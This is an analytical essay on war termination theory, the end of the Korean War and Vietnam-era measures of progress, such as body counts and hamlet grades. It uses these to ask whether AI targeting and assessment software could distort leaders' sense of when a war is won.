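# How AI decision support might distort leaders' judgment of when a war is won

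## What winning means and why wars end

War termination is the process by which the parties to a war stop fighting, and the study of that process. Some wars end because one side can no longer fight. More often, leaders on both sides decide to stop while they could still go on, basing that decision partly on reports of how the war is going. Software produces a growing share of those reports. It sorts drone footage, proposes targets, estimates damage and sometimes forecasts what the enemy will do next. Its makers tend to tune it against things they can count, such as targets found and struck. Leaders who rely on it might fight on too long, stop too early, or change what they count as success without noticing. They might also see the war more clearly than earlier leaders did. Judging between these possibilities requires some idea of what winning is and why wars end.

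A government wins a war when it achieves its war aim, the political result it is fighting for. If it goes to war to stop rocket fire from across its border, it wins when the rockets stop and don't resume after its troops go home. Destroying the enemy's forces may or may not help bring that about, but it isn't part of the definition of victory.

Armies track two kinds of measure during a war. A measure of performance records what an army's own forces did, such as striking 40 launchers this week. A measure of effectiveness indicates whether those actions brought the desired result closer, such as a fall in rocket landings from 60 last week to 20 this week. An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and give decision-makers assessments, predictions or recommendations. In the rocket war, it could be a program that searches drone video for launchers and ranks them for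 attack. Such a program has good data on the 40 launchers but poorer data on why the rocket fire fell, since the enemy may be running out of rockets or saving them for next month. It has no data on whether the quiet will last once the troops leave.

Governments had trouble judging whether they were winning long before they had software to help. Tuck's *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars* (2015) reviews the measures they might use. Money spent and troops deployed are poor guides, because putting more into a war does not reliably bring better results. Casualty ratios and ground taken seem to be better guides, but Germany's advances into the Soviet Union in June and July 1941 were arguably early steps towards its defeat. In wars against insurgents, possible measures range from insurgents killed to children in school and voters registered, and there is no agreement on which to use.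 The enemy may also judge success by different criteria, so both sides can believe they are winning. A government also has to know what it is fighting for before it can measure progress, but war aims are often vague or undeclared, and they change. By 1918, in Tuck's example, Field Marshal Hindenburg had redefined Germany's objective as avoiding surrender, so that fighting on until defeated could count as a kind of success.

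### Fighting as a correction of beliefs

The best-known account of why wars end is in *The Causes of War* (1973), by the historian Geoffrey Blainey. Blainey studied about three centuries of wars and found that leaders usually begin them as optimists. Two governments quarrel over something important, and neither gives way because each thinks it is the stronger. Blainey calls war "a dispute about measurements", in a phrase quoted by Kirkus Reviews. Fighting settles the dispute because it is "the most reliable and most objective test" of who is stronger, as he writes in a passage quoted in a Hoover Institution review. Once the two sides roughly agree on their relative strength, they can agree on terms. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, reviewing two later books on the subject, borrows Blainey's phrase "stinging ice of reality" to describe how combat lowers inflated hopes.

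Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turned this kind of reasoning into a bargaining model. Both sides lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war eventually produces. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is worth an expected $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon therefore shifted the question to what stops leaders from finding such a split.

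Fearon wrote about how wars start, and others have applied the same reasoning to the war itself. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003) describes the start, conduct and end of a war as one continuous bargain.

Set the prize at 1, and suppose countries A and B are fighting over it. It could be a strip of land that they can divide in any proportion. Let pA be A's estimate of the chance that A will win, and let pB be B's estimate of that same chance. Let cA and cB be what each side would lose by fighting on, in the same units as the prize. If A fights on, it expects to end up on average with pA of the prize, less its costs, so it will accept any share of at least pA − cA. B expects to keep 1 − pB by fighting on, less its own costs, so the most it will concede to A is pB + cB. A deal exists only if A's minimum is no greater than B's maximum, which rearranges to:

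pA − pB ≤ cA + cB

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting on. It runs from pA − cA to pB + cB, where pA and pB are each side's estimate of the chance that A will win, and cA and cB are their costs of fighting on. Peace is possible as long as the two estimates differ by no more than the combined costs.

Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and each would lose 0.1 of the value of what they are fighting over by continuing the war. A will accept any share from 0.40 up and B will concede up to 0.60, so both would accept any deal in that range. Now suppose overly optimistic reports from the front raise A's estimate to 0.75, while the situation on the battlefield and B's estimate stay the same. A now demands at least 0.65 but B will still concede no more than 0.60, so the war continues.

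A's estimate could rise as far as 0.70 before the last possible deal disappeared. How much error the range can absorb depends on the costs of fighting, so anything that lowers those costs, AI included, leaves less room for mistakes. Reports that are too pessimistic do a different kind of harm. If they push A's estimate down to 0.25, A will settle for as little as 0.15. The war can end at once, but a shrewd opponent may get A to accept much less than 0.40, its real minimum. If both sides come to believe 0.75, the range moves up to between 0.65 and 0.85, so a shared error changes the terms of peace but does not prevent it the way a gap between their errors can.

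Fearon's model measures the costs of war relative to how much a side values what it is fighting over. A leader who comes to care more about the prize will therefore behave as if the costs of fighting had fallen. So when war aims grow during a war, the bargaining range narrows even if everyone correctly estimates who is winning.

Blainey attributed the differing estimates to moods and to nations evading reality. Fearon separates three possible causes. Emotion, such as nationalist pride, may bias the leaders, the world may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or each side may know things that the other doesn't. Fearon argues that only private knowledge is a strictly rational explanation, because fully rational people with identical information should arrive at identical odds. The two sides could tell each other what they know, but they have reasons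 to lie. A weak state gains by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may need to hide its plans.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought Japan's chances were about even if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning therefore added up to well over 1. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by announcing that its army was better than it looked, because Russia had no reason to believe it.

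A commander misled by software about the war is a case of complexity, a possibility that Fearon calls "entirely plausible" but sets aside because it falls short of full rationality. A perfectly rational leader would therefore be hard to mislead in this way. Such a leader would know that the enemy has information the software lacks, and would discount the software's estimate accordingly. The worry about AI reports is that leaders will not discount them enough.

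Fearon also corrects Blainey by pointing out that two sides can agree exactly on who would win and still fight, because one of them misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. In the earlier example, where both estimates are 0.5, suppose A wrongly believes that fighting on would cost B 0.2. A will then think B would concede up to 0.70, and may hold out for 0.65 when B's real limit is 0.60, missing a deal that was available. A needs to know both pA and how much B's leaders will put up with. Counts of launchers and tanks destroyed are some evidence of the first, but much less of the second.

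Fighting is supposed to correct such mistakes, and Slantchev describes two ways it does. Battles and each side's behavior in negotiations both give evidence of real strength, though battles are much harder to fake. In the example, A might launch an offensive that gains almost nothing. Its estimate then drops from 0.75 to 0.68, it will now accept 0.58, and a deal between 0.58 and 0.60 becomes possible. But A's leader learns about the offensive from a report. If the report consists mainly of targets struck, and the offensive struck a great many, the estimate might stay at 0.75 or go up. AI decision support could delay the end of a war at this step, though so far this is an inference from a theoretical model.

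Tuck adds that whether to stop depends on how the war will go from now on, and nobody can check a forecast in advance. In Afghanistan between 2012 and 2014, most of the American-led coalition's troops were about to leave. That gave the coalition good reason to want a settlement and the Taliban little reason to grant one, even if both sides agreed about how the war was going. An AI system that describes the present perfectly can still leave a leader with the wrong idea of whether to wait.

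### What wrong estimates do not explain

If wars were only disagreements about strength, they should be short. Powell notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, but six lasted five years or more. Civil wars last far longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. People who have fought each other every week for a decade are probably not still learning how strong the other side is. Powell quotes a later remark by Fearon that after a few years, both sides of an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve quite accurately.

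Powell's other objection is that learning can lead to war. Through the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and tried ever larger concessions. As that uncertainty shrank, the British government grew more willing to fight, because it had concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote a few days before the war that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, there was no way to accommodate him. Powell allows that Germany may still have misread Britain's resolve in 1939, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's all-out air offensive in the summer of 1940 as the result of such a misreading.

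Powell instead points to the commitment problem, in which a settlement fails because one side cannot make the other believe it will keep its promises later. The usual cause is a large, fast shift in power. In the bargaining model, suppose both sides agree that A would win with a chance of 0.7 today but only 0.3 next year, because B is rearming, and that each would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. By fighting now, A can expect 0.6. If A settles, B can reopen the question next year, and A will then get 0.4 at best. B would gladly promise to leave A with 0.6 permanently, but it cannot bind itself and no court would enforce the promise. So A fights now, even though neither side has misjudged anything. Powell describes another route to war between well-informed states, in which guarding against an enemy indefinitely may take more resources than trying to get rid of it.

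*How Wars End* (Reiter 2009) combines this idea with the older one about information. In an essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, Reiter says the puzzle was why some governments refuse to negotiate even when they are plainly losing. They refuse because they expect the other side to break any peace. In May 1940, with France falling, Halifax wanted to explore terms with Hitler. Churchill refused because he expected Germany to demand the fleet and the colonies, which would have left Britain at its mercy. In the summer of 1864, Abraham Lincoln believed that insisting on emancipation would cost him the presidential election, but he would not give it up to get peace. He feared that retreating on it would encourage the southern states to break whatever agreement they signed. A government that thinks this way may aim for total victory despite its losses and poor chances, since an enemy under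 occupation or a new regime cannot go back on a deal.

But most wars do not end that way. Slantchev reports that, by Reiter's own count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or in a regime that the victor imposed. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) estimate that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 stopped short of total military victory. If distrust kept those wars going, something must have resolved it before they stopped, and the theory does not explain how fighting does that. Reiter suggests that a side may lose hope of victory or face sharply rising costs, may capture ground that makes it safer, or may find a third party to guarantee the peace. Slantchev finds these explanations reasonable but asks why it takes a war to bring them about. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue that both sides want peace so much that neither can credibly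 threaten a long war against an opponent who attacks by surprise. Destruction makes the threat more credible by reducing what there is to gain from fighting on. Peace then tends to come when both sides are nearly exhausted, sometimes after they have lost more than what they were fighting over was worth.

The argument so far treats a country as if it were one person, but leaders have fates of their own. Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, sorts regimes into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no say. Leaders of mixed regimes are likely to lose office and then be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether they lose a war narrowly or disastrously. Accepting a modest defeat doesn't protect them, so it makes sense for them personally to keep fighting and hope, which Goemans calls a gamble for resurrection. Wars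 that mixed regimes are losing do last longer than others, and they kill more people on both sides. The book *War and Punishment* (2000) develops the argument through the cases of Germany, Britain, France and Russia in the First World War.

Later work mostly supports the idea but complicates it. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, find that leaders concede more readily when losing office would hurt them less. Prorok argues that the leaders who gamble are mainly those whose people hold them responsible for the war. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) find that wars ending in defeat are shorter when the losing side replaces its foreign minister, which suggests that a leader may be able to give up a war and let somebody else take the blame. They did not test whether the leader then escapes punishment.

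Elizabeth Stanley goes furthest into the politics inside each country. In *Ending the Korean War* (2009), she starts from the same bargaining model and asks why the bargaining range so often fails to open even after the battlefield evidence is in. She identifies three kinds of obstacle. With a preference obstacle, leaders benefit from the war and do not want it to end. With an information obstacle, they fail to learn from the war, because their information is bad, because parts of the government have different information or follow incompatible indicators, or because they are biased. (Scott Gartner calls the measure an organisation mainly relies on its dominant indicator.) With an entrapment obstacle, leaders want to stop but allies or domestic opponents prevent them. *Paths to Peace* (2009), her book on the same war, argues that these obstacles become institutionalised over time, which makes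 longer wars harder to end. The deadlock usually ends when there is a change in the small group of people who make foreign policy. Blainey had similarly noticed that countries stop fighting once more cautious people replace the optimists who began the war.

Slantchev thinks this is the right direction for research but that Stanley has made it look too easy. By leaving out commitment problems, Stanley has to treat every long war as a failure to learn or to escape, when some may be rational. It also matters what causes the change of government. Stalin's death was not caused by the Korean War, but Churchill came to power in May 1940 because the existing policy had failed. In cases like Churchill's, the new government is a result of whatever discredited the old one.

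### The last fifteen months in Korea

The end of the Korean War is the best case for testing these theories against each other, because Reiter and Stanley give conflicting explanations of it.

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. An American-led United Nations force joined the South's side and China joined the North's, and within a year the front had settled close to where it started. According to Birtle's *Years of Stalemate*, a US Army history, Truman, Mao and Stalin had all concluded from that year of fighting that total victory was not worth pursuing. Truce talks opened in July 1951 but deadlocked over where to draw the line, and the communist side walked out in August. The UN forces then took a series of ridges and suffered about 40,000 casualties. In late October the communist negotiators came back, dropped their demand for the old border and accepted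 the existing front. Birtle thinks the offensive was probably a key reason. Up to this point the war went much as Blainey and Fearon would expect, with fighting changing the two sides' estimates and therefore the terms they would accept.

The Korean War ought to have ended soon after. The remaining dispute was mostly about prisoners. The Geneva Conventions called for a full exchange, but in April 1952 the UN side screened the 170,000 prisoners it held, and only about 70,000 said they wanted to go back. It declared that it would send nobody home by force. China and North Korea demanded that all prisoners be returned. The Lieber Institute's *Prisoner of War Repatriation and Interpretive Choice* (2025) cites the legal scholar Howard Levie's judgment that without this dispute the armistice would probably have come in June or July 1952 instead of July 1953. An estimate in the same article puts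 UN casualties over fifteen months of negotiation at 125,000, and Chinese and North Korean losses possibly in the hundreds of thousands. In the end, prisoners who did not ask to go home did not have to. Two-thirds of the roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners went to Taiwan, according to *The Hijacked War*. Admiral Joy, who had led the UN negotiators, later estimated that voluntary repatriation had prolonged the war by more than a year.

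Reiter explains the delay as a commitment problem. The UN side held far more prisoners than the communists, so a full exchange would have returned many soldiers to North Korea and China. This would have shifted the balance of power towards them, and they might then have broken the armistice. In his account, the United States fought on to prevent that shift.

Slantchev knows of no evidence that American leaders reasoned this way, and notes that Stanley found none either. Stanley's research does show that Truman publicly committed to voluntary repatriation without thinking through how the communists would react, and that many officials then saw it as a matter of principle and reputation. Slantchev also questions whether returning prisoners would have strengthened the communist armies, since the Soviet Union had punished its own soldiers when they came home from captivity after the Second World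 War.

Stanley attributes the delay in ending the war to obstacles in three capitals. Stalin was benefiting from the war and did not want to end it. China had become willing to compromise but depended on Soviet aid, so Stalin could keep it fighting. The Truman administration saw Korea as one front in a worldwide Soviet advance, the view set out in the 1950 policy paper NSC-68. It could not back down on the prisoners for domestic reasons and did not want to escalate for strategic reasons. Eisenhower took office in January 1953. As a Republican he was freer to compromise, and he openly threatened to escalate. Stalin died in March, and the talks resumed on 26 April. By 4 June, according to a chronology from Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs, the communist side had accepted most of the final UN proposals.

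Slantchev finds each part of Stanley's argument plausible but doubts the argument as a whole. He asks exactly how Stalin could have kept China in the war, since a threat to cut off aid means little to a country that is about to stop fighting. By Stanley's own account the aid was also expensive, and China paid for it in loans and food. If Stalin was the real obstacle, the Truman administration was right to watch Moscow, and it is odd to fault it for failing to notice that China had softened. Eisenhower could threaten escalation partly because Truman's unpopular mobilisation had by then produced the necessary forces.

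Slantchev offers a simpler explanation, though he warns that it may not be what happened. In this account, Mao had domestic reasons to keep fighting, such as consolidating power and avoiding the embarrassment of prisoners who refused to return. Stalin encouraged him for as long as it was safe. Eisenhower's threat to extend the war into China made it unsafe, and Mao and Stalin both reconsidered. Stalin's death then helped the Americans believe that the change was real. Eisenhower took office less than two months before Stalin died, so we can't use timing to choose between this explanation and Stanley's. Slantchev also warns that theories this abstract leave so much room for interpretation that a historian can fit almost any war to them.

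None of the three accounts relies on a mistaken belief about who was winning. All the main governments had given up on total victory two years before the armistice. Slantchev's account does depend on a changed belief, but that belief was about the cost of fighting on. In the model's terms, a new president's threat raised the cost the communist side expected, which raised the most it would concede.

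### Which causes faulty reports can touch

Bad reporting can do the most direct harm to a leader's estimate of the chance of winning, and the next most to estimates of losses and expense. A report can overstate what a campaign is achieving, understate its losses and expense, or encourage a wrong guess about how much more the enemy will bear. Stanley's information obstacle covers these errors and also disagreement inside a government. If every department reads the same AI system's output, they may stop arguing over incompatible indicators, but they may also all make the same mistake, with nobody left to notice it. This is conjecture, though it follows fairly closely from Stanley's list.

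Commitment problems are a mixed case. No battlefield report can make an enemy's promises binding, and when power really is about to shift, accurate information about the shift is what makes a government fight. But the fear of a future threat also rests on estimates, which can be wrong. Reiter gives the example of Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration went to war because it thought no agreement with Saddam Hussein would hold, and Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. A system that overstated how fast an enemy was rebuilding could create the same fear during a war and make total victory look necessary when a limited peace would have been enough.

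Better reports would do little about the remaining causes. A leader who faces prison after any defeat will fight on even when an accurate estimate puts the chance of winning at one in ten. Flattering numbers might help such a leader keep the support of colleagues and the public, but they are not the reason for the decision. A government that benefits from the war, as Stanley thinks Stalin's did, need not be misinformed to prolong it. An ally that cannot get out may also understand its position very well. At the truce talks in Korea, both sides knew where the front line ran and had agreed to stop on it. They were still fighting over whether prisoners had to go home, which no count of targets could have settled.

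## Vietnam and the theory of wartime measures

Unlike Korea, Vietnam had no front line for most of the war, so the United States had to find other ways to tell whether it was winning. It began sending combat troops in 1965 to keep the South Vietnamese government from losing to a communist insurgency. The insurgents, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, controlled much of the countryside, and regular troops from North Vietnam fought alongside them. The United States wanted a secure, stable, non-communist South Vietnam. General William Westmoreland commanded the American forces from a headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had used statistics to manage air operations in the Second World War and wanted them for this war too.

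*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) shows that the army counted almost everything in Vietnam, although many histories say it judged its progress only by counting enemy dead. MACV's monthly reports covered air sorties, weapons losses, the security of roads, hamlet defences and much else. Crane (2012), reviewing the later book version, gives the daily output of reports as 14,000 pounds of paper. In Daddis's judgment MACV "went about measuring everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". It had never settled on a strategy, so it had no definite goal against which to measure progress, and few people analysed the data once it came in. Commentators could find figures to support almost any view of the war. In 1970 *Time* magazine concluded that "every assessment of the war is self-contradictory" (reprinted by History News Network).

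### Counting the dead

The soldiers who fought also counted many of the bodies. Under MACV's 1966 rules, a confirmed kill required a body that someone had seen. The body had to be that of a male of fighting age or of someone known to have carried arms, so an unarmed male farmer of fighting age could qualify. Observers in aircraft were supposed to apply the same test. Soldiers rarely marked the corpses, so two units could count the same one.

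Units had good reasons to overstate enemy deaths. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest that gave a platoon ten points for each possible body and took away 500 for each of its own men killed, so a platoon that lost one man needed fifty bodies to break even. McNamara visited a division in October 1966 and expressed displeasure that its count was lower than another's. Pentagon systems analysts saw that nobody was penalized for overstating enemy losses, while a low figure led to questions about why so many Americans had died for so little. In late 1965 MACV's chief of staff demanded a count from a besieged camp at Pleiku before its commander had sent anyone outside the wire. By the time the commander reported forty enemy casualties, Saigon had already announced five times that number. Moïse's *The War in Numbers* quotes Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led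 the 1991 war against Iraq, recalling that when he had no figure to give, his superiors told him to make one up.

The total body count may still have been about right. Moïse points out that artillery and bombers killed many people whose bodies no one could inspect, that others died of disease, and that the communists often carried off their dead. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the invented ones. An article in War on the Rocks puts MACV's error at no more than fifteen or twenty percent, because the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where officers made more conservative assessments. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since Moïse says that troops could seldom check the places that were shelled or bombed, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the total than it seems.

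Even an accurate count of enemy casualties would have been weak evidence of progress towards the war aim. In Operation Attleboro, between September and November 1966, American units reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on the Viet Cong's 9th Division near the Cambodian border. General William DePuy, who took charge of the fighting, thought they had crippled the division. In Daddis's account, the Viet Cong had stopped fighting and withdrawn towards their bases in Cambodia. They came back when the Americans left, and their political organisation in the villages had survived.

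The body count also changed how soldiers fought. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, quote the military analyst Andrew Krepinevich, who thought the army gave commanders a reason to shoot first by ranking body counts above the security of the population. They also cite a commendation that Westmoreland issued to the 11th Infantry Brigade for its claim of 128 killed at My Lai, where the victims turned out to be civilians. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target.

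### The crossover point

Body counts mattered so much in 1966 because Westmoreland needed them to judge whether he was meeting a goal that Washington had approved. At a conference in Honolulu that February, McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave him several goals. He was to increase the population living in secure areas by ten percent, open more roads and railways, and bring another 235,000 people under government control. By the end of the year, he was also to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could field men. Beyond that crossover point, the communist forces would begin to shrink. Westmoreland ranked inflicting losses above the other goals because he thought the government could not win over villages while large enemy units were free to attack them.

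To find the crossover point, MACV had to compare enemy losses with enemy replacements. It estimated losses from the body count, plus an allowance for wounded men who later died or never fought again. This allowance was at first 28 for every 100 known dead, and had risen to 35 by 1967. Such a small change could determine whether MACV concluded that the enemy force was growing or shrinking. If troops counted 1,000 bodies in a month when the enemy added 1,300 men, estimated losses would be 1,280 with the lower allowance, fewer than the replacements, but 1,350 with the higher one.

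The other half of the comparison depended on intelligence about the enemy's numbers. Moïse finds that MACV's estimate of guerrillas and militia stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 until October 1967. He does not think the numbers in this category deserve even to be called guesses. Yet official statistics showed that the war had passed the crossover point in December 1966, according to a history that Blanken and Lepore cite.

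By May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief was ready to raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. Westmoreland blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. At conferences that summer, even the lowest estimates analysts could make any case for put total enemy strength well over 400,000, when MACV had told the press 297,000. MACV then dropped the militias and the communists' political staff from its total, and the total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October, although its estimates of guerrillas and support troops had gone up. On 31 January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam, MACV counted 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it had revised the January figure to 93,501, which meant the original count had missed about two in five.

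Better intelligence would have corrected those figures, but the enemy also had some control over its own losses. One army report that Daddis cites found that the communists started 88 percent of the fighting, so they could reduce their losses by waiting. According to HistoryNet's *Measuring the Metrics Problem in Vietnam*, MACV had no sure way to tell an enemy too weak to fight from one waiting for a better moment.

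### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, measured something closer to the war aim. American district advisers graded nearly every hamlet in South Vietnam on its security and on services such as schools and health care. Grade A meant the government had essentially eliminated the insurgents from the hamlet, and grades B and C meant its control was reasonably secure. In D and E hamlets the insurgents were strong, especially at night. A final category, VC, was for hamlets the insurgents controlled outright.

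MACV inferred from the grades how much of the country the government held. In Moïse's tables, about 40 percent of hamlets had grades A to C in January 1967 and 45 percent a year later. The share fell back to 40 percent by May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, then rose to 81 percent by January 1970. Even then, less than 4 percent had grade A, because the government was extending weak control as widely as it could.

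The system had several upward biases. American and South Vietnamese officers could influence the grades, and good grades helped their careers. If the insurgents controlled a place completely, the government might not list it as a hamlet, which kept it out of the count of hamlets lost. Bombing and shelling also distorted the population figures by driving almost everyone out of some communist areas. Each person who fled reduced the share of people living under communist control, even if the government had won no one over. Crane adds that the grades came from the subjective judgment of more than 250 advisers, most of whom knew too little of the language and culture.

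Still, Moïse considers the grades more realistic than either the body counts or the estimates of enemy strength. They went down when the war went badly, which is some evidence for that. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* later used the grades and found that killings of civilians varied with which side controlled the territory, as theories of civil war predict. That pattern would probably not have appeared if the grades had been mostly noise. But a hamlet's grade described who controlled it that month, usually with American forces in the country. It was much weaker evidence of whether South Vietnam could hold on alone, and by 1972 the war was turning into a conventional one that depended on battle lines again.

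*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012) studies Vietnam and Afghanistan and faults the practice of gathering numbers from a whole war and assessing them at a central headquarters, because wars against insurgents are too unpredictable for it. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, attempts to improve assessment suffer from an "overreliance on aggregated quantitative" data. In the hamlet grades, for example, the national figure of 81 percent combined hamlets that had driven out the insurgents with hamlets where a few soldiers had just arrived, so an official in Washington could not tell from it which kind was growing.

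In *Are We Winning Yet?*, published in War on the Rocks, Mark Stout doubts that more data can settle whether a war is being won. He borrows a distinction from intelligence work between secrets, which someone could find out, and mysteries, which have no answer yet because they depend on what people will do. Where a terrorist leader is hiding is a secret, but what he will do next week is a mystery. Stout suspects that the question of who is winning is usually a mystery too. That seems too strong for the whole question, since who controls a village today is a secret in his sense. His view applies much better to who will control the village in three years.

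### Watching one number

In a passage that Daddis quotes, Scott Gartner argues that a modern battlefield produces more information than anyone can fully assess, so people reduce it to a few specific indicators, one of them dominant.

Gartner also argues that organisations react mainly to how fast their dominant indicator changes. Suppose an army's dominant indicator is its own deaths, which number 100, 110, 120 and 130 in successive months. The war is getting worse, but by the same amount each month, so the army will probably carry on. If the next two months bring 160 and 220 deaths, the monthly increase jumps from 10 to 30 and then 60, and the army is much more likely to change its strategy. A war that gets worse at a steady pace can therefore continue for a long time without anyone feeling forced to reconsider it.

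Different parts of a government may rely on different dominant indicators, so one can see success where another sees failure. The publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's lists the American decision to de-escalate after Tet among Gartner's cases, along with two British naval decisions in the world wars. Moïse's figures show how such a disagreement could have arisen in Vietnam. American combat deaths rose from 774 in December 1967 to 1,202 in January and 2,124 in February, so the monthly increase more than doubled. The communists were also suffering very heavy casualties. An officer who judged the war by enemy losses could think it was going better than ever, while an official who judged it by American deaths had good reason to ask for the policy review that followed.

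It is less clear how well the theory fits the rest of the war. Daddis uses Gartner's concept to argue that MACV failed because it never identified dominant indicators, but he also calls enemy deaths an "increasingly dominant indicator" in 1966. Both can be true if body counts were the dominant indicator for fighting units while headquarters went on collecting everything else. But if each office can have its own dominant indicator, the theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because a historian who knows what an office decided can look for a number that would explain it.

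### A leader who can see only the measure

Daddis blames the bad measures on inexperience and an unclear strategy. Blanken and Lepore look at what happens when a measure also serves as an incentive. In their model, a leader represents the president and senior advisers, and a commander represents the forces in the field. The commander knows how strong the enemy is and decides how to respond. The leader sees only the value of some measure and cannot observe the enemy's strength, the commander's decision or its results.

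The model assumes that commanders always use all their resources, which rules out shirking. An aligned commander does whatever most advances the leader's aim and ignores the measure, while a measure-maximiser does whatever produces the highest reading, hoping for medals or promotion. The war ends only when the leader is certain that the aim's true value has reached the goal.

In their example the goal is 10. The enemy is either weak or strong, and the commander can attack directly or indirectly. A direct attack works best against a weak enemy, and an indirect attack against a strong one. The table gives the true value of each combination and the readings on three possible measures, with descriptive names added.

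| Enemy | Attack | True value | Correct-attack score | Perverse score | Compromise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the commander is a measure-maximiser and the leader uses the correct-attack score. The right attack earns 1 and the wrong attack earns 0, so the commander has perfect incentives and always picks the right one. But the leader sees a 1 every time and cannot tell a true value of 20 from a true value of 5. If the enemy was weak, the leader keeps fighting even though the war has already achieved its goal.

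With the perverse score, the commander attacks a weak enemy indirectly, for a reading of 1, and a strong enemy directly, for a reading of 2. A leader who understands these incentives can work out from the reading exactly what happened. But the commander chooses the worse attack in both cases, and the true value never gets above 2. The compromise score works better. Against a weak enemy, the commander attacks directly for a reading of 2. No other outcome gives that reading, so the leader knows that the true value is 20 and stops the war. Against a strong enemy, both attacks give a reading of 1, so the leader learns that the enemy is strong but not which attack the commander chose.

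A measure is informative if different situations produce different readings. It gives good incentives if the choice that gets a commander the best reading is also the one that best serves the aim. Making a measure more informative may not improve its incentives, and vice versa.

The result in this example depends heavily on the leader requiring certainty, but real leaders usually stop wars on a judgment of the odds. Suppose the leader thinks weak and strong enemies are equally likely, and is willing to stop once the expected value reaches 10. On the correct-attack score, a reading of 1 implies an expected value of 12.5, halfway between 20 and 5. The leader will stop every time, and half the time that will be too early. So the same uninformative measure can prolong a war or cut it short, depending on how sure the leader wants to be.

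Blanken and Lepore next ask how a leader should divide effort between information and incentives. The leader's expected payoff is:

U = μ[V₀ − Φ₀(x)] + (1 − μ)[V₁(y) − Φ₁(x, y)] − C(x + y)

Here x is how informative the measure is, y is how good its incentives are, and μ is the leader's estimate of the chance that the commander is aligned. V₀ and V₁ are what an aligned commander and a measure-maximiser can each expect to achieve now, Φ₀ and Φ₁ are the expected future costs of the war under each, and C is the cost of the measure. Apart from that cost, incentives matter only in the part of the formula weighted by 1 − μ, because an aligned commander doesn't respond to them. The more the leader trusts the commander, the less valuable good incentives seem, and the more effort the leader puts into information instead. This leads to Blanken and Lepore's first proposition, that a leader who thinks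 a measure-maximiser might be aligned will invest too much in information and too little in incentives.

One analogy compares an aligned commander to the Second World War, when most American soldiers were draftees who could go home only once the war was won. It compares a measure-maximiser to Vietnam, where soldiers went home after a year whatever happened. The contrast has some merit, though a draftee in 1944 could also hope that other men would win the war for him.

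The second proposition is that such a leader will also be too optimistic. For example, a report of 100 enemy dead might imply a true value of 12 if it comes from an aligned commander and 4 if it comes from a measure-maximiser. A leader who thinks the two are equally likely expects 8 (half of 12 plus half of 4). If the commander is a measure-maximiser, that estimate is double the true value of 4.

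The same report can mean such different things for two reasons. First, a measure-maximiser gets a higher count than an aligned commander would in the same conditions, so if both report 100, the measure-maximiser must have been working in worse conditions. Suppose an aligned commander could have achieved a true value of only 7 in those conditions. Second, the measure-maximiser's choices, such as shelling a village to raise the count, lower the true value from 7 to 4.

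The proposition guarantees optimism only about commanders who chase the measure. If the commander is aligned, the same leader expects 8 when the truth is 12, and may fight on after passing a goal of 10. A leader whose odds are right will make no error on average. The proof also assumes the leader's trust stays fixed, though a sensible leader who keeps receiving implausibly high counts should become suspicious. The model leaves out false reporting, which Blanken and Lepore mention in a note as a separate problem. Every count in the model is honest, so software that counted perfectly would not remove the bias.

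The proof also assumes that, if the commander's actions stay the same, any conditions that raise the reading also raise the true value. Body counts can easily violate this assumption, since a patrol on the same route will kill more enemy soldiers when there are more of them to meet. In early 1968 the communists had expanded their forces and were gaining territory while suffering very heavy casualties, so the count rose partly because the war had got worse for the United States.

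When the rule fails, the argument about conditions can reverse. The measure-maximiser who reports 100 dead may have been working where enemies were fewer, which is a better situation. Perhaps an aligned commander would have achieved 15 there. The leader expects 12.5, which is still too optimistic if chasing the count reduces the result to 4, but slightly too pessimistic if it reduces it only to 13. The proposition therefore no longer determines the direction of the error. But a leader who does not realise that the rule has failed may mistake enemy reinforcements for progress, even when the commander is aligned and every report is true.

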